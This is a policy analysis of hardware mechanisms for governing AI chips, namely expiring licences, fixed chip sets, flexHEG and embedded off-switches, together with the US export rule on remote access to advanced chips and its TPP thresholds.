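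Petrie would give the licensing key to the regulator rather than the manufacturer, because the manufacturer might worry about bad publicity if it refused a customer. He suggests that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, could be required to sign. The manufacturer's key still matters because the firmware stores the regulator's public key, and anyone able to sign firmware could replace that key with a different one.

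In Petrie's design, a chip loses the unused part of its licence when it loses power, and some firmware updates require cutting the power. The chip may also have little protected memory for recording used licences, perhaps tens or hundreds of bits. With 100 bits and one bit per licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years, and every power cut would use up another licence. Operators would then have a reason to postpone security updates. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request fresh authorisation each time it starts, which needs less memory but more contact with the regulator.

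Sites without an internet connection are less of a problem, because their staff could email a list of chips to the regulator and load the licences by hand. NVIDIA already licenses software this way to some customers, whose licence servers have no connection to the company.

RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) proposed a gentler version. According to Ansari, the scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features, and would reduce a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. At 1%, the 808 Rubin GPUs in the earlier examples would need about 2.8 years instead of ten days to reach the AI Act's threshold. An operator could compensate by using a hundred times as many GPUs, but it would be hard to hide 80,800 unlicensed GPUs.

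### Fixed sets of chips

The RAND researchers also proposed the fixed set, in which chips in an authorised group, or pod, communicate at full speed but have only slow links to anything outside. Ansari describes a version that grew out of a BIS request for comment and limits communication outside the pod to 1 gigabyte per second. A Rubin GPU can exchange data within its rack 3,600 times faster.

A limit that operators cannot change alone would restrict the network links, which attestation mostly fails to cover. An operator who cabled two halls together would get a very slow connection between them. A US draft rule, since withdrawn, included software to block large clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the connections between components. A chip could then exchange data only with chips that had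 a matching key, and whoever issued the keys could limit their number. In the version from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the exporter could update the limit after sale.

Repairs are a serious problem because a replacement GPU isn't in the set. If operators replace 6% of GPUs a year, a rack of 72 needs about four new GPUs annually. If each approval took a week, the rack would be missing a GPU for about a month each year. An automatic service could approve replacements faster, but it would have to remove the old GPU from the set at the same time. Otherwise, an operator could enlarge its cluster by reporting failures that never happened.

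A larger doubt is whether slow links would still prevent large training runs. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The computers that trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters occupies 2 terabytes. One link at the proposed limit would need 33 minutes to send it, but a rack of 72 GPUs, each sending a share, would need only 28 seconds. It is unclear whether developers can train the most capable models while synchronising so rarely. If they can, a limit of 1 gigabyte per second for each chip would not stop them. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would block frontier training but still permit other demanding work.

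### FlexHEG and its rule updates

A fixed set enforces one kind of rule, while a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee could enforce many. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass such a system's checks without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main components. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against the rules. A secure enclosure protects the hardware by either showing evidence of tampering or responding to it. In the more robust design, the guarantee processor has direct access to the accelerator's data path, so nobody has to rely on the accelerator to report its activity correctly. Another company might be able to build this by modifying the accelerator's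 network card.

Suppose a rule limits each training run to 10^25 operations. The guarantee processors would count the operations on each accelerator and exchange totals over encrypted links, so that an operator couldn't avoid the rule by splitting the run. They would block further work once the run reached the limit.

Suppose the parties raise the limit from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. The accelerators keep the same firmware, parts and cabling, but machines that would have stopped at 10^25 operations will continue. The update is therefore a configuration change, and a certificate issued for the old rules doesn't cover the new ones. A laboratory would have to test the new rules, because a counting error could allow forbidden runs on every machine at once. Each guarantee processor would need to report a hash of its current rules, and a ratchet would have to stop operators from restoring a more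 permissive set.

Under Petrie and Aarne's design, the system accepts an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have authorised it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a multilateral process secured by cryptography. If an update needs *k* signatures from *n* parties, the number of parties that can block it is

*n − k + 1*

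If four of five governments must sign an update, any two can block it. That protects a cautious government from a looser rule, but it also lets two governments delay an urgent repair. Petrie and Aarne allow different kinds of update to require different approvals, so a repair might need only three signatures while raising a limit would need all five. Someone would then have to classify each update, much as certification bodies have to separate minor changes from major ones.

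An update could also change the rules for approving later updates. This would be useful when a government joined or left a treaty, but three governments might use it to remove the veto held by the other two. A cautious treaty partner should insist that any change to the approval rules require at least as many signatures as the strictest rule it affects.

Signatures show that the parties agreed to the code, but not that it works. Petrie and Aarne want the system to be open source so that outsiders can look for mistakes and backdoors. According to Ansari, the designers recommend building the guarantee processor on an open root of trust such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, which suggests that such reviews are worthwhile.

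The enclosure would restrict maintenance more than any rule would, because a technician who opened it to reach a failed component might trigger the tamper response. Petrie and Aarne say the design must either allow regular maintenance or let clusters keep working with some hardware broken. They also propose keeping the added cost to roughly 1–2% in typical cases, or 5% if regulators require the system.

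Baker and colleagues see an advantage in keeping verification hardware separate from the AI chip. When both are on one chip, improving security can mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, which its maker has commercial reasons to resist. But separate security hardware has a poor record against people who can take it apart. One expert told Baker's team that security researchers had broken the protections of every hardware security module (a device that guards cryptographic keys) they had obtained.

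### Petrie's embedded blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip instead of relying on a single guarded component. Each block does a simple but necessary job, such as sending data left or right, and stops when its licence runs out. One wrong step can spoil a whole calculation, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without disrupting the jobs they do.

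Each block generates a random nonce and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator or a group of treaty members. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. Petrie uses expiring permissions because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded place. Unlike his earlier licences, these would not depend on firmware, so a firmware update could not remove them.

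Petrie estimates that checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 per block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors,

*10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million*

*400 million / 80 billion = 0.5%*

The arithmetic is right, but 0.5% is a share of the transistors. Petrie calls it a share of the chip's area, which is true only if the blocks are packed as densely as everything else. The figure also leaves out the circuits that carry nonces and licences around the chip. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block a tight limit once designers add defences against voltage glitches and against attackers who measure the chip's timing or power use. Even if each block were four times as large, 10,000 of them would use only 2% of the transistors. Designing and testing the blocks seems a bigger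 obstacle than finding room for them.

Licensing so many blocks would also require a very large number of signatures. Petrie's calculations assume two licences per block per day, so a site with 100,000 accelerators would need two billion a day, or about 23,000 signatures a second. Computers can produce signatures at that rate, but the keys would be in constant use instead of locked in a vault. A thief who copied them could unlock chips indefinitely, because nobody could replace the public key built into chips already sold. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

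Every restart sets the blocks' allowances to zero, so technicians would need new licences after any repair that cut the power. A site that lost its connection would stop once its allowances ran out. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. If someone destroyed every copy of the authoriser's keys, the chips would never work again.

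### Feasibility and development times

Ansari rates most of these mechanisms as some way from use. On his scale, a "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, one that "requires R&D" is plausible but lacks a working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Limits on cluster size imposed outside the chip | Near-term |
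| Licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Verification of training by flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches, such as Petrie's blocks | Requires R&D |
| Remote disabling | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Limits on communication built into the chip | Speculative |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative |

Where his sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to deploy. By that estimate, chip makers that started in April 2026, when he published his ratings, would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

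Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years, for flexHEG built into accelerators. This allows one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier AI. In 2024, Petrie thought firmware licences could be ready within a year because they would use security features that chips like the H100 already appear to have. They would also share those chips' weakness against physical attack. A government that needed controls quickly could start with firmware licences, but a treaty partner worried about physical attacks by a state's laboratories would have to wait for something stronger.

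Ansari warns that delay is also risky. Governments can impose such mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and he thinks this concentration may not last.

### The dispute over remote disabling

Advocates want expiring licences mainly because chips are so hard to control after export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes US licences for chip sales to China that require the seller to identify later users and restrict resale. The report expresses doubt that anyone can verify compliance once the chips are in China. With an expiring licence, officials could make a diverted chip useless without finding it. If renewal had depended on a weekly location check, the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would have stopped working soon after they reached China.

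The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends offline licensing, fixed sets and bandwidth limits for this purpose. CNAS adds that buyers could benefit, because the United States might allow sales to countries where it would otherwise ban them over smuggling risk. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that chip makers could gain customers.

In 2025, NVIDIA objected to kill switches on security grounds, calling them a gift to hackers. A hacker who stole a licensing key could unlock smuggled chips but couldn't use the key to stop anyone else's chips. Attacking the licensing service would be more damaging. If a hospital and a bank both depended on weekly licences, an attack that kept the service down for more than a week could stop the chips at both, even without an "off" command. CNAS shares some of this concern and cites the Clipper chip, a US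 government design with a back door through which officials could read private data, as an example to avoid.

Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disabling because it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over their infrastructure. He points out that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and can't shut down a nuclear plant remotely. He doesn't think better engineering can remove these countries' objection. According to Ansari, the flexHEG designers concede that fully automatic enforcement is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of sovereignty.

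CNAS replies that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability" and that it doesn't advocate one. A licensed chip does keep running until its allowance is gone, but the issuer can refuse the next licence, so the buyer's only protection is the notice it gets. A one-year licence gives an honest buyer up to a year to find other hardware, but it also lets a smuggler use the chips for that long. With a one-day licence, the issuer can stop the chips within a day by refusing to renew, which is very close to having a kill switch.

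Sharing the key could help. For example, renewal could require signatures from two of three parties: the exporting country, the importing country and a neutral body. Neither country could then decide alone whether the chips keep running, but the importer and the neutral body could together keep them running over the exporter's objection. Two parties to a treaty might accept that, but an export-control agency probably wouldn't, because it would lose the final decision.

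## What export rules require when a data centre changes

US officials already control some uses of chips abroad, although the chips have no built-in mechanism to enforce those controls. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the United States has needed a licence to start providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This applies even if the chips have been in its racks for years and the operator does not change any firmware, settings or cables.

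### A licence that depends on the customer

Earlier US rules stopped companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but appeared to let them rent time on the same chips in other countries. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers.

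The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to a covered company, directly or through an intermediary. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country listed as under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

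The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. TPP, the measure of chip speed in US export rules, is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips concerned.

An exporter counts as knowing of a prohibited use if it is aware that one is highly probable. To show that it lacked this knowledge, the exporter has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including how it checks who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. There are fewer innocent explanations for a data centre not answering than for a GPU not responding, though a promise of confidentiality to customers might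 be one.

BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply. The National Law Review notes that the section doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported.

### How many chips reach the threshold

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

*1,979 × 8 = 15,832*

and the number of H100s that reach the threshold is

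*12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96*

A data centre that gives covered companies access to 758 H100s is therefore just over the limit. That many GPUs would fit in 95 eight-GPU servers. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs would be enough, and these would fit in five racks of 72. The limit is small compared with the size of a large data centre, but 758 H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit rate could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 193 days.

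TPP comes from the manufacturer's performance figures, so an operator can't lower it by switching on a slower protected mode or leaving the chips idle half the time. It is also a rate, so it doesn't depend on how long the customer rents the chips.

The limit applies to the computing power that covered companies can use, not the size of the data centre. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 500 to a Chinese company and stay below the limit, at 7,916,000 TPP. If the customer later rented 300 more, the total would rise to 12,665,600 and the operator would need a licence. The only change to the data centre might be an entry in the software that assigns machines to customers.

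It is less clear whether to count several customers separately or together. The rule's introduction refers to "an entity", but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the calculation as covering access received by "companies" within the rule's scope. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rented 300 H100s, none would exceed the limit alone, but together they would have 14,248,800 TPP. A cautious operator would add their totals together.

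### Two sites that become one

The rule also adds up the access that covered companies have across "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose an operator rents Chinese companies 400 H100s at each of two separate sites. It then connects the sites so that its software can send any customer's work to either one.

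| Arrangement | H100s available to Chinese companies | Aggregate TPP | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A alone | 400 | 6,332,800 | No |
| Site B alone | 400 | 6,332,800 | No |
| A and B linked | 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes |

Each of the 800 GPUs has the same identity, firmware and location as before, and would return the same measurements. The rule covers digital links as well as physical ones, so software that shares work over an existing connection could count as a link without a new cable.

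An ordinary internet connection between two sites presumably doesn't count as linking them, or nearly every data centre in the world would be part of one facility. But many arrangements are harder to classify, such as when an operator keeps the two sites' GPUs separate but stores backups of each site's data at the other. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how the rule adds sites together, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to covered companies from the rest.

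A routine upgrade could also put a single site over the limit. If the operator replaced site A's 400 H100s with 400 B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, the Chinese customers there would have access to 14,400,000 TPP even without site B. Officials would have a new shipment to examine in that case, whereas linking the sites requires no shipment.

### Changes after delivery

An exporter considers the data centre's expected use at the time of sale. If the data centre later starts providing significant computing power to covered companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, to obtain a licence.

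The law firm WilmerHale quotes the US Bureau of Industry and Security as treating a change from a permitted use of chips to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", a term already in the export regulations. The chips do not have to move for this to count as a transfer. An operator can be responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips, and the rule makes no exception for foreign data centres run by US companies.

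The operator may also need a licence because of a change at the customer. Suppose a company in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Japan, and a Chinese group then buys the Singaporean company. The customer's ultimate parent is now in China, so the operator would appear to need a licence to continue the same service on the same machines. It might learn of the purchase only from the news. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also applies to customers that train or provide models for covered companies. The operator could therefore need a licence even if the Singaporean company kept its owner but agreed to train a model for a Chinese firm.

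BIS relies partly on exporters to warn recipients. According to The National Law Review, an exporter that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient that switching to the restricted use later will need authorisation, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. Exporters didn't have to give this notice with earlier shipments, but a change of use can require a licence for those chips too. BIS can also tell individual companies that they need a licence for particular items.

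The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their intended use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. An operator that moved its servers from Japan to Malaysia would therefore need a licence even if all its customers were Japanese. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities.

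### Recommender systems

A data centre doesn't need a section 744.24 licence to run a "commercial recommender system" for a covered company. Online retailers and social media companies use these systems to choose which products or posts to show someone. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security than other uses.

According to the definition WilmerHale quotes, the exclusion covers only tools designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. It does not cover any system that generates new content. The exporter also has to report the arrangement to BIS.

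The same GPU can rank videos and train a language model, so an operator could stop qualifying for the exclusion simply by running a different program. If a Chinese retailer rented 800 H100s for recommendations but also used them for a chatbot at weekends, it would no longer be using them exclusively for recommendations. The GPUs' firmware measurements would be the same for both uses.

### The 90 days for existing services

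Data centres that provided significant computing power to covered companies before the rule's publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule requires operators to have the licence by then, so an operator that has applied could still miss the deadline while BIS considers its application.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift for the operator. It also doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS apparently has the 12,000,000 limit in mind.

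BIS now says that a different section, 744.23, has restricted some existing services since 2023. In its view, exporting chips to a data centre abroad already required a licence if a covered company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. It asks companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

The two tests can give different results. If a Chinese company uses 60 of a small site's 100 H100s, it has 60% of the computing power but only 949,920 TPP, so only the older test applies. If it uses 4,000 of a large site's 10,000, it has 40% of the computing power but more than 63 million TPP, so only the new test applies.

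Morrison Foerster calls claims by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about past services "contestable". In its May guidance, BIS (2026) had told genuine data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips. But this reassurance covered only operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the export rules, and BIS now appears to think that some of those activities were not.

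### What hardware could help officials check

The rule's conditions concern machines, networks, companies and purposes, and hardware can report on some of these much better than others.

| Question under the rule | What hardware could contribute | What else officials would need |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips does the site have? | Signed reports of model and identity | A table of each model's TPP |
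| How many are there? | One signed answer from each working chip | A search for chips that are boxed or undeclared |
| Which country are they in? | Limits on distance from timed replies | A visit, if the limits are too wide |
| Does the site share work with another? | Perhaps records from network taps | Network plans and software settings |
| How many chips can a covered company use? | Perhaps signed records of which account used each chip | Contracts and bills |
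| Who ultimately owns the customer? | Nothing | Company registers and ownership records |
| Does the customer only run a recommender system? | Perhaps hashes of the programs | The programs themselves, and records of use |

Hardware could be most useful for clearing small sites. If officials could establish that a data centre had only 700 H100s and no links to other sites, its total would be 11,082,400 TPP. That would be within the limit whoever its customers were, so nobody would have to investigate the customers' ownership. Signed answers could show that the 700 chips were there, but someone would still have to check that the operator had no others and that the site was separate.

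The licence for a site with 10,000 H100s depends mainly on contracts and ownership records, and very little on the chip count. NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, could help identify the chips, but it can't show that a customer's parent company is in Shanghai.

The monthly reports for the five high-risk countries could connect the two kinds of evidence if they identified individual chips. According to The National Law Review's list, they include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity, but not the chips' serial numbers or digital identities. Officials could learn from a report that a Malaysian site received 400 GPUs, but they couldn't tell whether the 400 GPUs that later answered a challenge were the same ones. Adding the identifiers would be easy, since the manufacturer already has them.

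A separate set of US licence conditions, for chips sold to China, requires a qualified independent laboratory to carry out a technical review of every shipment before it leaves the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The final recipient must then screen its customers to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. The laboratory reviews each shipment once, but the recipient must keep screening, because it could comply for a year and then rent the chips to a prohibited company.

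### Breaking a condition and losing a certificate's support

An operator that changes its hardware from the configuration evaluated for a certificate can no longer rely on that certificate, but it hasn't necessarily broken the law. Under section 744.24, providing the restricted service without a licence is itself the violation, even if the customer uses the chips for weather forecasts, and BIS doesn't have to show that any harm followed.

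| Change at a certified data centre | Effect on the product certificate | Effect under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator installs a security update that nobody has certified | No support for the new version | None |
| The operator turns off protected mode | No support while the mode is off | None |
| The operator rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company | None | Licence needed, unless the exclusion applies |
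| A Chinese group buys a customer with 800 H100s | None | Licence probably needed |
| The operator links two sites that together pass the limit | An assumption about the network may fail | Licence needed, unless the exclusion applies |

Section 744.24 also differs from the EU's test for a substantial modification, which concerns changes to the product. A customer can change owners without altering the product.

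An exporter's liability under section 744.24 depends on what it knew or should have asked about, so records of customer checks can protect the exporter even if a customer lied. A certificate, however, depends on conditions that can fail without anyone noticing, and keeping records does not restore them.

Normally only the vendor can ask a certification body to accept a changed product, whereas an operator can apply to BIS for an export licence itself and may have a duty to do so. A customer can rely on a certificate again once the operator restores the evaluated settings and shows that nobody tampered with the server in the meantime. By contrast, an operator that ends an unlicensed service stops violating the export rules but has still broken them in the months before.

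A valid certificate is therefore no evidence that a data centre complies with section 744.24, nor is a BIS licence evidence that its servers are secure, so an official who wants to establish both has to ask for evidence of each.

### The withdrawn draft and the Chip Security Act

In March 2026, the US government withdrew a draft export rule that would have given the operator's configuration a direct legal effect. The rule would have exempted small installations if exporters monitored them and buyers ran software to prevent clustering. If an administrator had removed the software, the installation would have lost its exemption, even if the operator had moved no chips and taken on no new customers.

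The software condition addressed the risk that a buyer could evade any exemption for small sites by buying four small installations and joining them later. It would also have been easier to check remotely than a customer's ownership, because a signed report could show whether the approved software was running. But an administrator can remove software, so a fixed set of chips would be harder to get around. The November rule leaves the choice of network to the operator and counts linked sites together.

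The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification for advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, had reached a different user, or had been tampered with. Trying to disable or spoof the location check would count as tampering even if the chip had not moved.

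The Chip Security Act is still a bill, with versions in the Senate (S. 1705) and the House (H.R. 3447). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes what it calls "untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warns that rushed requirements could damage trust in American chips. The association's members have an interest in the outcome because they would have to build the mechanisms, but the statement identifies a real difficulty with a 180-day deadline.

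Location checks can't identify a GPU's customer, so the Act would mainly help officials find smuggled chips, while section 744.24 deals with chips that stay where the exporter said they would be.

### Whether BIS can regulate remote access

BIS used to say that renting out computing power was outside its rules. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion from January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't send its customer any commodity, software or technology. For example, a customer in China who trains a model on a chip in Malaysia doesn't receive the chip.

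BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to access through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026. The bill has not become law, and BIS has now acted without it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round restrictions on shipments. BIS also says there that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within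 the government.

BIS's position is probably stronger on some parts of the rule than on others. Requiring a licence to ship a chip to a data centre with a known prohibited use looks much like other controls on how buyers use exported goods. A new rental contract is harder to describe as a transfer when the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner. The 90-day requirement looks weaker still, because it covers services that began before the rule and BIS doesn't identify the prohibition behind it.

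A foreign operator may decide to comply before any court settles the question, because BIS's power over the next shipment of chips is much clearer than its power over rental contracts. The rule mentions temporary export bans and placement on the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign parties, as possible responses to evasion. An operator that replaces its accelerators every few years would risk a great deal by ignoring BIS, while one that already has all the American chips it needs, or plans to buy Chinese ones next, would risk less.
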